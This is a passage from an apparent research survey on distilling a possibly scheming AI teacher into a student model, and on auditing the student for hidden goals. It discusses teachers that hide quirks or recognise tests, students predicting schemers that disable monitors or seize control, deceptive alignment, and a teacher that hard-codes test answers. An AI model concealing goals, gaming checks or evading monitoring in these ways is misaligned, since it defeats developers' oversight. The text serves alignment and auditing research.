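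Another approach is to adapt the teacher to the student. *TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a 3-billion-parameter teacher's reasoning closer to what a 0.5-billion-parameter student could follow, while still rewarding correct answers. The student's average score rose from 39.2 with the original teacher to 45.5 with the adapted one. Simply training the teacher to imitate the student was riskier. On one task, the teacher's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8%, and students taught by later versions of it did worse than students of the original. If the teacher is untrusted, more reinforcement learning also gives it more opportunities to learn to exploit its rewards.

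In on-policy distillation, a stronger teacher may not give much better guidance. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) had students answer each question 16 times and compared how teachers scored the right and wrong attempts. On a hard general-knowledge test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher scored wrong attempts better than right ones on 59.7% of questions, and a 32-billion-parameter one did so on 65.6%. On mathematics, the figures were between 34% and 39% for all three Qwen teachers. Each score is the sum of a divergence over every token, so some wrong attempts may have scored better only because they were shorter. Even so, a teacher that can solve a problem may be a poor guide for a student that approaches it differently.

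All these students are small, and most are much smaller than their teachers. Greenblatt's student can be as large as its teacher and start from the same base model, so it should easily be able to represent what the teacher learned. The capacity gap matters more if a developer chooses a weaker or unrelated student for safety.

### Work that reviewers cannot judge

Whether a reviewer can judge the teacher's work depends heavily on the task. Kajitsuka and colleagues discarded every solution whose final answer was wrong, which took no mathematical insight because they already had the answers. A computer can check a formal proof that no person could have found. Such checks still work when the teacher is far better than any human.

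Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy to apply. Teachers are therefore likely to surpass human reviewers first on tasks that can be checked automatically, where developers need those reviewers least. But an automatic check covers only what somebody wrote it to test. A program can pass every test and still contain a security hole, and a correct solution can include reasoning about how to cheat.

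Open-ended work has no such check. It can take years to find out whether a research direction was good, and even then people may disagree. METR's staff could tell that the models' evaluation designs were not useful, so human review still worked, but those designs were also not worth copying. Review will become difficult when a teacher's designs are good enough to copy and only an even better researcher could spot a flaw in them. Greenblatt warns that this could happen when a student is trained on alignment research from a scheming teacher.

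Most of the direct evidence that reviewers miss problems, including the *BAITBENCH* results, comes from work that people can judge, because these experiments need a correct label to compare with. If no person can supply one, the developer no longer knows how often the filter fails. The developer could plant known flaws in good work and count how many the reviewers find, but a more capable model might make subtler mistakes than the ones people think to plant.

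Demonstrations of long tasks also take a long time to review. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 demonstrations, each of which would take a skilled person 27 hours to produce, and a reviewer needs a tenth of that time to check one. Checking them all would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work.

A teacher that knows developers will distil it might also shape its outputs to influence the student. Zhan and colleagues showed that developers can train a teacher to be much harder to learn from while keeping its performance, but their result is not evidence that a model would do this on its own.

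### When the student is no longer weak

A weak student can have bad propensities and do little damage, because it usually fails at anything difficult. Successful distillation removes this protection by making the student more capable. Suppose a weak student tries to get round its monitoring in one task in 1,000 and succeeds in one attempt in 1,000, so it gets round the monitoring in one task in a million. A stronger student tries in only one task in 10,000 but succeeds half the time, so it gets round the monitoring in one task in 20,000. That is 50 times as often as the weak student, even though it tries a tenth as often.

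The same habit can also become more dangerous when a model gets new tasks, and developers who distil a stronger student usually want to give it a bigger job. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* points out that a spam filter may be perfectly safe as long as it cannot affect which messages people send or receive. The post argues that alignment always depends on an agent's tasks and available actions, so a model that was safe in its old job may not be safe in a bigger one.

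This claim follows almost by definition from the developer's goal, so it hardly needs testing. Experiments can test whether stronger students lose bad propensities as they gain skill, and the results so far are not encouraging. The habit of deleting things passed to student agents with 14 and 32 billion parameters as well as to smaller ones.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Christiano's main proposal, iterated distillation and amplification, is to build up an AI's ability in small steps, with a person directing the work at each one.

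1. A person demonstrates a task, and a first model learns to do it in the same way.
2. The person receives many copies of the model as assistants and uses them to solve harder problems. This is amplification.
3. The developer trains a new model to reproduce what the whole team does, but much faster. This is distillation.
4. Copies of the new model become the person's assistants, and the cycle repeats.

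If $H$ is the person and $A_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds, then

$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)\big).$$

To build a very capable personal assistant, for example, a person might have one copy of the current assistant find a time for a client's weekly meetings, another choose lunch and a third balance the budget. The person then combines the results. The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, using its neural network to guide a search for better moves and then training the network to predict the moves the search had chosen.

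Ability could grow quickly if each new model learns to reproduce the work of a person helped by ten copies of the previous model. Suppose the first model can do what a person does in a day, and the person works for one day in each round. The first team does 11 days' work, the second 111 and the third 1,111. But errors can accumulate. If each of those 1,111 days of work has an independent 0.1% chance of including something harmful, the chance that at least one does is about 67%.

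The scheme addresses the loss of safety through weakness by giving the student a target meant to be safe at every level of ability. It also addresses the problem of review, because the team overseeing a new model is stronger than a person alone. A developer who already has an untrusted teacher could also use a team for review, with a person and many copies of a trusted model dividing a long demonstration into parts and checking them all. This would catch a bad line of code more easily than a flaw visible only to someone who understands the whole design.

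*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* focuses on the team of a person and AI assistants that the next model learns from. It has little objection to the distillation step and treats whether that step works as a question for experiment. The person cannot understand everything the assistants do, so they rely on summaries. Whoever writes the summaries can steer the person's decisions, even using only true statements. And if the person asks several copies of the model for a plan and stops at the first one they like, the next model learns to produce plans that people quickly accept. After a few rounds, the models might be very good at manipulating people.

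A commenter replies that each model is meant to learn to be helpful and keep the person in control, rather than to learn human values in full. This may be easier to learn and may tolerate more errors, though the commenter adds that this advantage could be an illusion.

### How exact the imitation must be

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI set out a more basic objection in 2018, and Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky liked the idea of imitation because it could avoid a common problem with training for results. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out radio signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have only that person's properties, so it would not add such side effects.

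His objection is that imitating a person exactly may be harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats a historical master than one whose moves a scholar could not tell from the master's. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI able to imitate people exactly would therefore already have to be extremely powerful, and the developer would need some reason to trust it to imitate them.

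Relaxing the standard might remove the guarantee. A copy exactly like a good person but slightly less intelligent would probably be fine, while one that only looks right to a human inspector could include anything the inspector cannot detect. Yudkowsky wanted to know how quickly safety declines between these two cases.

He also doubted that a team of trustworthy parts would be trustworthy as a whole. Good people could each carry out a small part of a calculation without understanding its purpose, so their good intentions would not affect the result. He asked how assistants who know only arithmetic and each work for a single day could together invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were blindly running some larger program.

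Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible but said his approach did not depend on it. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, so the many mistakes an imperfect copy would make should leave it less competent but not hostile. He aimed to start with weak models that are not optimising for anything harmful, then combine them in ways that add ability but not harmful optimisation.

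Christiano relied on two further techniques to keep harmful optimisation out. The first is informed oversight, in which a stronger overseer with some view of the model's internal reasoning checks whether an action has a hidden bad purpose. The second is to search for the situations in which a model is most likely to behave badly, or for proof that it won't. He thought both were hard problems but saw no reason yet for great pessimism. He said that if either proved impossible, he would largely accept that the approach was doomed.

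He was less confident in some proposed ways of making imitation reliable. One was to train a million predictors, in the hope that at least one was faithful, and remove those that predicted badly. Yudkowsky objected that this could make the system a million times slower. Christiano agreed that such a slowdown would be unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be unacceptable too.

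The disagreement is therefore largely about which errors imitation produces. The experiments on subliminal transfer give Yudkowsky's side some support, because they show that a student can have a trait that every reviewer misses. But in those experiments the trait came from the teacher, so they do not show that an imperfect copy of a safe teacher develops harmful goals of its own. Whether it does depends partly on whether goals can arise inside an imitator.

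In Christiano's scheme, the student copies a team the developer trusts, so a more exact copy is safer. An exact copy of an untrusted teacher, however, would have all of the teacher's faults.

### Why a stronger teacher can also help

Greater capability also makes some parts of safety distillation easier. A capable teacher can easily supply demonstrations on tasks where the results can be reliably checked. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, expects that distilling the results of reinforcement learning will mostly continue to take very little compute compared with the reinforcement learning.

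A stronger teacher also solves more problems honestly, so unless it cheats more often, cheats make up a smaller share of the attempts that pass the tests. But developers usually want a stronger teacher so they can move on to harder tasks, and they lose this advantage when they do.

The additional demonstrations are useful in themselves. On tasks with known answers, Kajitsuka and colleagues found that stronger teachers helped mainly by supplying more correct solutions, rather than by reasoning better in each one. For open-ended work such as alignment research, a strong teacher can supply thousands of proposals just as easily, but the developer still needs someone who can tell which are good.

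## Whether imitating a planner produces another planner

Christiano expected an imperfect copy of a safe person to be less competent but not hostile. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), the AI researcher David Krueger gives a three-step argument for doubting this.

1. People choose many of their actions by planning. A flexible model that prefers simple explanations should therefore learn to predict those actions by planning too.
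2. The model will probably not learn exactly the right planning process.
3. It may therefore plan towards something its developers did not intend, and a planner of that kind is likely to seek power or resources as a means to its ends.

Yudkowsky had objected that exact imitation is too hard, whereas Krueger worries about what an inexact imitation might contain. Krueger's argument applies to any teacher whose decisions look like long-term planning, so it covers capable AI agents as well as humans.

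Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead, while the model infers the same kind of planning without the limit. Suppose the person picks the action that earns the most over the next $H$ hours:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid a].$$

In an invented example, an agent can either repair a server and earn 1 unit an hour from then on, or spend 12 hours taking over other people's machines and then earn 3 units an hour. With a planning horizon of $H = 10$ hours, the repair earns 10 units and the takeover earns nothing. With $H = 100$, the repair earns 100 units and the takeover earns 264. If no demonstration offers a plan that takes longer than ten hours to pay off, a planner with a ten-hour limit behaves identically in the data to one with no limit, and the planner with no limit is slightly simpler to describe.

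Krueger was unsure how much this matters. The errors might be harmless, and developers might be able to choose a type of model that cannot plan. A person may also use information the model never sees to make decisions, and the model might then learn something quite unlike the person's planning.

### The case that imitating people is safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter first observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly, and training pushes towards good imitation. They then answer six opposing arguments, two of which matter most here.

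One argument is Krueger's, which they restate as a claim about optimal behaviour. "Achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler idea and then seize control to make sure it achieves the goal. They reply that an imitator has to fit all its data, and a model that predicts ordinary human behaviour in most situations and optimal behaviour in a few would be oddly complicated. Also, no human has behaved optimally in this extreme sense, and someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from someone who takes over the world to make sure the paper is good.

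A small calculation shows how this reply works. Suppose the unlimited planner takes ten fewer bits to describe than the human one, so the imitator initially gives it $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight. Now the imitator sees a person pass up a ruthless long-term plan. The human model gave that choice a probability of 0.9 and the unlimited planner 0.01. After two such demonstrations, the ratio is

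$$1{,}024 \times \left(\frac{0.01}{0.9}\right)^2 \approx 0.13,$$

and the human model is ahead.

Krueger and Cohen discussed this point earlier in the online thread *Just Imitate Humans?*. Cohen argued that human data would immediately rule out any dangerous planner. Krueger called this a very good argument but imagined a neural network that learns in sudden insights. Such a network might learn to plan before it learns that people plan within limits and with particular shortcuts, and it could be dangerous during the time between. A developer who deploys only the finished student avoids most of that period, provided the data contain enough examples to teach the limits.

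The other argument comes from work on deceptive alignment by Hubinger and colleagues (2019). A network might contain an agent that has its own goal and knows it is in training. The agent would imitate well so that training leaves it unchanged, then act on its goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter point out that the original argument was about reinforcement learning, and they give two reasons to doubt the version about imitation.

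First, training would favour such an agent only for making accurate predictions, which doesn't require it to believe that the world continues after the current prediction, let alone that it will later be deployed. Second, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do, and during training the hidden agent only has to pass that answer on. Cohen and Hutter argue that this takes no intelligence, so training should wear the agent away or put its parameters to better use. They are less confident in the second reason because it depends on the network's design. If the two parts share parameters, training's effect on the agent is harder to predict.

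### When the teacher is an unsafe agent

The opening argument fails when the teacher is unsafe, because a perfect imitation would be dangerous too. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators of humans with agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term, and want regulators to restrict these long-term planners. A developer who distils an untrusted agent is training a model to imitate the kind of system that Cohen and Hutter consider dangerous.

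Their reply to Krueger holds only in part. Demonstrations can still show that the teacher is less extreme than an unlimited planner, but they cannot easily rule out the teacher's own goals as an explanation of its behaviour. If the teacher hides its scheming, or the filter removes every trajectory that would reveal it, "helps the user" and "helps the user until a safe chance to seize control appears" fit the remaining data equally well. What the student learns then depends on which explanation is simpler, which one the starting checkpoint is biased towards, and whether harmless text carries traces of the teacher's goal.

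The replies about deceptive alignment are also much weaker when the teacher is a scheming AI. Believing that it is an AI system in training does little to help a model imitate people, but a student may predict a scheming teacher better if it represents the teacher's belief that developers are watching. The planner inside the student also helps to predict each action. The replies still make it less likely that the student contains a second agent, separate from the imitation, with its own goal.

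In reply to another argument, Cohen and Hutter note that a plan computed inside an imitator does nothing until something carries it out. This offers little reassurance about a coding agent, because the commands it writes are executed. If the student predicts that its teacher would disable the monitor at this point, it writes the command to do so.

It is an open question how much of the teacher's scheming the student needs to represent. On a routine bug, a scheming agent and an honest one may write almost the same repair, in which case the student gains little by modelling the difference. The student might learn to plan repairs without learning the teacher's other goals.

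### What chess networks learned from search

Krueger's first step can be tested in chess, where the teacher can be a search program that certainly plans. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues distilled the chess engine Stockfish 16, which examines many sequences of moves before choosing a move. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave about 15 billion examples. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. It then played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining any sequences.

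The student reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles. Almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data, so the student cannot have memorised its answers. But the teacher solved 99.8% of the puzzles and was rated about 410 points higher in a tournament between programs. By the usual rating formula, the student would score about 9% against the teacher.

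The student also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. When several moves had a predicted winning chance near 100%, it could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and eventually draw. It had learned to judge positions like a planner but not to stick to a plan. This was partly because the data gave every forced checkmate the same value, whether it was three moves away or ten. The network also had no memory of its earlier moves. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move in such winning positions.

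The network might still have looked ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined this in the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Leela's network is also trained to imitate a planner, since it learns to predict which moves the engine's own search examines most. Jenner and colleagues chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

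The researchers replaced the network's activations for one square of the board with those from a slightly altered position. The destination square of the player's second move was unusually important, even though nothing had moved there yet. Replacing its activations typically cut the probability of the correct first move from, say, 50% to 13%. A simple classifier could also predict the second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but only in difficult positions that it solves.

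*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found more look-ahead, with traces of moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, and signs that the network evaluates more than one line of play. The seventh move seemed close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, and the effects varied greatly between types of position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) showed that Leela's network can work out the right move and still play another. In thousands of puzzles, the solution was the preferred move in the middle layers but not in the final output. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safe, quiet moves over winning sacrifices. When the researchers pushed the activations away from this caution, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

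The teacher did not make this mistake. On those puzzles, the search that supplies Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its effort into the correct move. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network fell back on a rule of thumb that usually works. This supports Krueger's second step, since the student learned to plan to some extent, but not in the way its teacher does. The error made the student more cautious than its teacher, the opposite of Krueger's example. Less reassuringly, a small change to the activations could bring out a skill that the student's ordinary play did not show.

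Networks trained to imitate search also remain weaker than search in unfamiliar conditions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size on Stockfish's best moves. On puzzles with combinations of pieces it had never seen, the network found Stockfish's first choice 67.7% of the time, against 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. But on artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks, 90.2% of its moves were legal and only 2% matched Stockfish's. It also played worse than programs with explicit search when games began from shuffled starting positions. The rules had not changed, and a program that really searched would need only the rules.

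By contrast, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) found search-like planning in an agent that had no planner to imitate. The agent had learned through reinforcement learning to push boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. It could still form plans when the researchers added boxes or when walls appeared across its route. Planning can therefore arise from reward alone, so a student that does not learn to plan from its teacher may still learn to during later reinforcement learning.

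Chess networks that play without search have continued to improve. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that added more than 100 rating points to Leela and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Leela's network guides a search in those tournaments, so the strongest engines still plan explicitly.

Language models show some planning of this kind too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is a/an". Models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently chose the right article, partly because an internal representation of "accountant" made "an" more likely. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns that finding information about future words inside a model does not show that the model uses it, so claims about planning need experiments that change the model's activations.

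Looking a few moves or words ahead is far from pursuing a goal in the world. But a chess network can only look ahead within its fixed number of layers, whereas a language model can plan further by writing the plan out. A student can learn to write such plans from its teacher's trajectories even if it does little planning internally.

### A student that predicts many agents

In a proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes a possibility between the student copying the teacher's goal and having no goal. The student may learn to predict a range of agents that would all have produced the demonstrations, and on new tasks it would behave like a sample from that range. Some of these agents might be honest, and others might be schemers with different strategies.

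Greenblatt thinks this could be substantially safer than a single schemer, partly because a single schemer may follow one well-chosen strategy everywhere, while a range of schemers includes some with poor strategies that a developer can detect. Suppose 5% of the predicted agents would misbehave clumsily in a test, and each test draws a new agent. A developer who runs 100 tests then has a 99.4% chance of seeing misbehaviour at least once ($1 - 0.95^{100}$). The student would also sometimes misbehave in real use, so the developer gains only by testing it before deployment.

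A predicted schemer would also have no direct control over the student's activations. If the developer trained the student to behave well in one setting, the predicted schemer might be unable to stop the change from spreading to other settings. A coherent schemer might be able to control its own activations and prevent that spread.

The range could be very narrow. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's behaviour less varied, and the exact pattern of the teacher's choices may closely identify the teacher. The student could then predict the teacher's rare failures with high confidence and behave just as the teacher would.

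If the student is only predicting a schemer, Greenblatt suggests training it to imitate humans or a weaker, trusted model. This should stop it predicting a schemer, because it learned to do so by imitating one. A little reinforcement learning could then restore its capability. The danger is that rewarding capability may also restore the scheming, because the schemer's behaviour is still the most capable the student can produce.

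A simplified model shows how quickly this could happen. If the student gives agent $i$ a weight $w_i$, and that agent earns an average reward $R_i$, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ moves the weights towards

$$w_i' \propto w_i\, e^{R_i/\beta}.$$

As an invented example, suppose the schemer starts with a weight of 5% and earns 0.9, while the other agents earn 0.6. The schemer's weight rises to about 51% with $\beta = 0.1$, and to about 95% with $\beta = 0.05$. If the schemer earns no more than the others, its weight does not rise above 5%. The developer therefore needs honest behaviour to earn as much as scheming does.

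In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) observed a similar narrowing in chess when they used self-play to further train a network that had learned from search. Without a penalty, its games collapsed onto a single opening line. A forward KL penalty, which grows when the network drops moves that the original network gave high probability, preserved the variety. A reverse KL penalty left the network's play about twice as concentrated.

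In nearly all the puzzles the network newly solved, the original had already ranked the right move second or third. The training recovered none where the original had given the right move less than about a 5% chance. By analogy, a short round of reinforcement learning might not revive a scheming strategy to which the student assigns a very low probability. But it could revive one to which the student already assigns a moderate probability, and a penalty that preserves variety would help keep that strategy available. The experiment lasted only about two thousand steps, and longer training might revive less likely strategies too.

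Greenblatt suggests testing a precaution, which is to label the training data. During distillation, the untrusted teacher's text follows the words "Potentially misaligned AI:" and the trusted model's text follows "Fully aligned AI:". The developer then does the reinforcement learning under the second label, hoping that the student gains skill while still behaving like the trusted model.

### Training on good behaviour alone

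Whether a student keeps a hidden condition such as "behave well only in training" depends on how training on good behaviour generalises. Researchers tested a simple version of this in 2026, mostly with a large Qwen model. They paired training prompts with later test prompts on which the model behaved differently. They then trained it only on the training prompts, where it already behaved as they wanted, and checked whether its behaviour on the test prompts changed.

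In one case, a model initially followed a label in the prompt asking for an answer in either English or Spanish. It was then trained only on English answers to prompts labelled for English. When tested on prompts labelled for Spanish, it still answered in English, so training on one condition of the policy had removed the model's behaviour under the other.

The researchers compared training on another model's answers, training on the model's own answers (self-distillation) and two kinds of reinforcement learning. All four changed the later behaviour in some cases, and training on another model's answers did so most often. The other model also obeyed both labels, so the effect was not subliminal transfer from a better-behaved teacher.

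A reader objected that training on another model's text often makes a model worse at following instructions in general, which could explain much of the effect. In response, the researchers counted a change only if the model kept more than 90% of its original scores on general knowledge, olympiad problems and following instructions. Self-distillation looked better under this rule because it damaged other abilities less. The broad conclusions did not change.

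A linear model illustrates one possible cause. Let the output be $u + vf$, where the label $f$ is 1 in training and −1 in the test. At first $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, so the output equals the label. Training fixes only the sum $u + v = 1$, and a penalty on large weights favours $u = v = 0.5$. The output in the test is then 0 instead of −1, so changing the label no longer reverses the behaviour. The researchers doubt that this is the whole cause, since it does not explain why other unused abilities mostly survive.

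Small details also changed the result, and the researchers found no general rule that predicts it. Training on Spanish answers did not make the model ignore a request for English. Training it to mention plants made it mention plants when asked for animals, but training it to mention elephants did not stop it from mentioning cats when asked. The later behaviour also changed less often when the training prompts required varied responses. Adding large amounts of unrelated instruction-following data did not prevent the change. The researchers had expected larger models to change less readily, but among the Qwen models they tested, the smaller ones changed less readily.

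These results are mildly encouraging for safety distillation. If training on good behaviour can remove a condition the model already follows, a student that starts without the condition should be less likely to learn it. But the conditions here were plain instructions in the prompt, and none of the models had a goal to protect. A scheming teacher's condition may depend on its whole understanding of its situation, and such a condition is much harder to replace with a fixed habit than one that depends on a label.

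## Testing the student for what the teacher hides

After choosing a student, filtering the demonstrations and adding a defence, a developer still has to find out what the student learned, and inspecting the training examples one by one is not enough. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a model may fail to learn a backdoor from a few poisoned examples alone, yet learn it reliably when the same examples are mixed with clean ones of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model identify which feature of the poisoned ones is the trigger.

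A clean audit of the teacher is not enough either, because a capable teacher may recognise the audit. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared how six open models process test prompts and real users' prompts. For every model, a simple classifier using the model's activations could distinguish the two kinds of prompt better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts gave no hint that the model had noticed the test. The paper also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

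### The distillation double bind

Prasanna and colleagues argue that distilling a suspect teacher into a weaker, trusted student should be useful whether or not the misalignment transfers, which they call the distillation double bind. If it transfers, the student may be worse than the teacher at hiding it, so auditing the student can produce evidence against the teacher. If it does not, the developer has a more capable model that is still safe.

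The argument fails if the student becomes both misaligned and capable enough to hide it. This would be worse than not distilling, because the developer might trust the student with sensitive work, such as monitoring the teacher.

Prasanna and colleagues studied the two halves of the dilemma separately. They used animal preferences to study how skill transfers, and secret habits to study how misalignment is exposed. Testing the whole dilemma would require a teacher whose own skill lets it evade audits, and no existing test model does this reliably.

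A developer could also train a separate student for each purpose. A student meant only for questioning could be trained on the teacher's everyday chat, from which it might pick up a hidden goal but learn little about how to evade an audit. However, an audit that found no problems in that student would not show that another student, trained on the teacher's difficult technical work, is safe.

### Fourteen hidden quirks

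The secret habits came from *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 test models by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). Each model has one of 14 "quirks", such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Prasanna and colleagues used models that had learned their quirk from 40,000 documents describing evaluations in which a fictional AI called PRISM-4 showed it.

At first, these models readily admitted their quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected their admissions, had another model rewrite them to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten replies.

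Prasanna and colleagues had each of these teachers answer ordinary chat prompts. For each teacher, they then trained a copy of the original Llama model, which lacked the quirk, to match the teacher's probabilities for its 20 most likely next tokens. They asked every teacher and student 50 questions, such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?", and sampled four answers to each. A judge model that had been told what the quirk was counted the answers in which the model admitted it.

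| System prompt during questioning | Teachers | Students, at their peak |
|---|---|---|
| Gives only the model's name and maker | 4% | 16% |
| Mentions a secret goal and asks for openness | 7% | 40% |
| Demands that the model state its goal and forbids denial | 22% | 65% |

These are averages over the 14 quirks. Each student's figure is the highest from 35 checkpoints, whereas each teacher took the test once. To see how much this favoured the students, the researchers simulated the best of 35 tests for each teacher. The teachers' averages rose only to 6.1%, 9.5% and 26.3%, so taking the highest of 35 scores explains little of the gap.

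For some quirks, confessions rose early in training and then fell. The researchers think the student learned the quirk first and the habit of hiding it later. The fall largely disappeared when the teachers had never been trained to hide their quirks, which supports this explanation. A developer should question the student at many checkpoints, because it may confess less at the end of training than it did earlier.

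The students could have learned about their quirks from training answers that openly displayed them. Such answers made up about 0.01% of the data for one quirk and more than 80% for flattery. The researchers removed them and trained new students on the remaining text alone, because the teacher's probabilities might still have revealed the quirk. The new students' confession rates did not differ significantly from those of students trained on the unfiltered text.

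One quirk, becoming much more peppy as a conversation went on, could not appear in the training data because the data contained only single replies. The student still confessed to it in more than 80% of answers under the strongest prompt, compared with 22.5% for its teacher.

As a control, the researchers distilled a teacher with no implanted quirk and checked its student's answers for each of the 14 quirks. Under the strongest prompt, this student's peak confession rate was at most 1.5% for 12 of the quirks. It was 16.5% for each of the other two, self-promotion and trying to make users emotionally attached, compared with 97% and 100% for the students whose teachers had those quirks. Even before distillation, the student model sometimes invented such goals when the prompt required one.

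The results were less encouraging for the two quirks closest to reward hacking. One teacher hard-coded test answers. Its student tended to admit only to giving confident solutions to difficult problems, and the researchers thought the judge was too lenient in counting this as a confession. The other teacher wrote easily exploited reward functions, and its student never confessed under the strongest prompt.

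### An auditor that does not know the quirk

A developer would not know what to look for, so the researchers also tested a "blind" auditor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 some of a model's answers and asked it to describe the hidden quirk or conclude that there was none. When given three answers produced under the strongest prompt, the auditor identified at least the topic of the quirk in 78% of trials for students and 38% for teachers. Under the prompt asking for openness, the figures were 61% and 21%. The researchers had chosen each student's checkpoint using the true quirk, so the test was not completely blind.

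The advantage under the strongest prompt shrank as the auditor saw more answers. With 20 answers, the auditor identified the topic for 87% of students and 80% of teachers. With 50 answers, it described the exact quirk less often for students (49%) than for teachers (62%). For example, it could tell that a student favoured animal welfare but usually missed that the quirk included withholding information from users who might harm animals. Under that prompt, a developer could learn nearly as much by asking the teacher more questions as by testing the student.

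False alarms were also common. When shown 50 answers from the student of the quirk-free teacher, the auditor reported a hidden quirk in about 82% of trials. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a student has a hidden goal. Even if the auditor detected every hidden goal, a report of one would raise that chance only to about 12%.

The content of the auditor's report is more informative than the fact that it reports something. Quirk-free models usually invented vague goals, such as maximising user engagement. Prasanna, commenting online as SebastianP, recommends comparing the student with one trained on a trusted model's data. Prasanna also concedes that mild misalignment would be harder to attribute to the teacher than something as explicit as advocating human extinction. Running many distillations makes attribution harder still, because each one is another chance for an alarming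 answer to appear by accident.

### When students do not confess

Prasanna and colleagues found that smaller students from a different base confessed at most 18% of the time, under the strongest prompt, compared with 22% for the teachers.

The method also worked poorly on teachers trained with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to hide their quirks. This training used the original confessions as examples of what not to say and the rewritten replies as examples of what to say. The KTO teachers confessed in 0.3% of answers and their students in 7%.

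One explanation is that KTO gives the teacher a stronger habit of hiding its quirk, and the student picks up this habit faster than it learns about the quirk. Prasanna and colleagues prefer the explanation that KTO leaves the teacher less aware of its quirk, so the student can acquire the quirk without being able to describe it.

To look for signs of awareness, they used a tool that translates activations into text. The quirk appeared in its output 32–41% of the time for ordinary teachers and 5–6% for KTO teachers. The KTO teachers also displayed their quirks in odd contexts. When asked to improve a sentence about a restaurant, the teacher with the animal welfare quirk added advice about where the restaurant gets its ingredients. But confessions by some students of KTO teachers also rose and then fell, as we would expect under the first explanation.

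Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) complicate the preferred explanation in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained a small add-on that makes models describe their own learned habits. It got a correct description at least occasionally from 50 of the 56 *AuditBench* models. The 14 KTO teachers are among those 56, so it must have worked on at least eight of them. Most of these teachers therefore still contain usable information about their quirks, though the add-on may extract information that the model cannot report by itself.

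A developer could also apply such an add-on to the teacher without distilling it. Training the add-on required hundreds of models with known habits, all derived from the same original model.

### Limiting what the student can copy

*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) found that limiting the student's ability to copy its teacher exposed more of the teacher's hidden behaviour. The researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. They chose a checkpoint that showed the preference when asked about animals or drinks, but rarely otherwise.

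They then distilled this suspect model in three ways. For the first student, they made the smallest change, adding a learned prefix equivalent to 16 tokens to the original model. For the second, they trained a larger add-on to the weights, and for the third, they trained all the weights. An automated auditor that did not know the topic examined each model in 30 separate sessions.

| Model audited | Sessions that found the owl preference | Sessions that found the Fanta preference |
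|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 33% |
| Student with a short prefix | 70% | 100% |
| Student with a larger add-on | 10% | 47% |
| Student with all weights trained | 17% | 47% |

The larger students learned the preference too, but also learned to keep it out of unrelated answers. Talaei and colleagues explain that the preference is a simple, consistent change, whereas the changes that mask it are spread out and harder to copy. Suppose the preference adds 2 to the score for "Fanta" on an unrelated prompt, and the masking changes subtract 1.8. A complete copy adds only 0.2 to the score, while a student that can learn only the preference adds 2. (These numbers are invented.)

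This is a concern for the double bind, because a student with enough capacity can copy the concealment as well as the preference. The short prefix may also have had an unusual advantage, because the researchers created the preference by training the suspect to imitate a model with a biased prompt, and a learned prefix works much like a prompt. They expect the method to work less well when a bias enters through poisoned data or a backdoor.

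### Questioning the student during training

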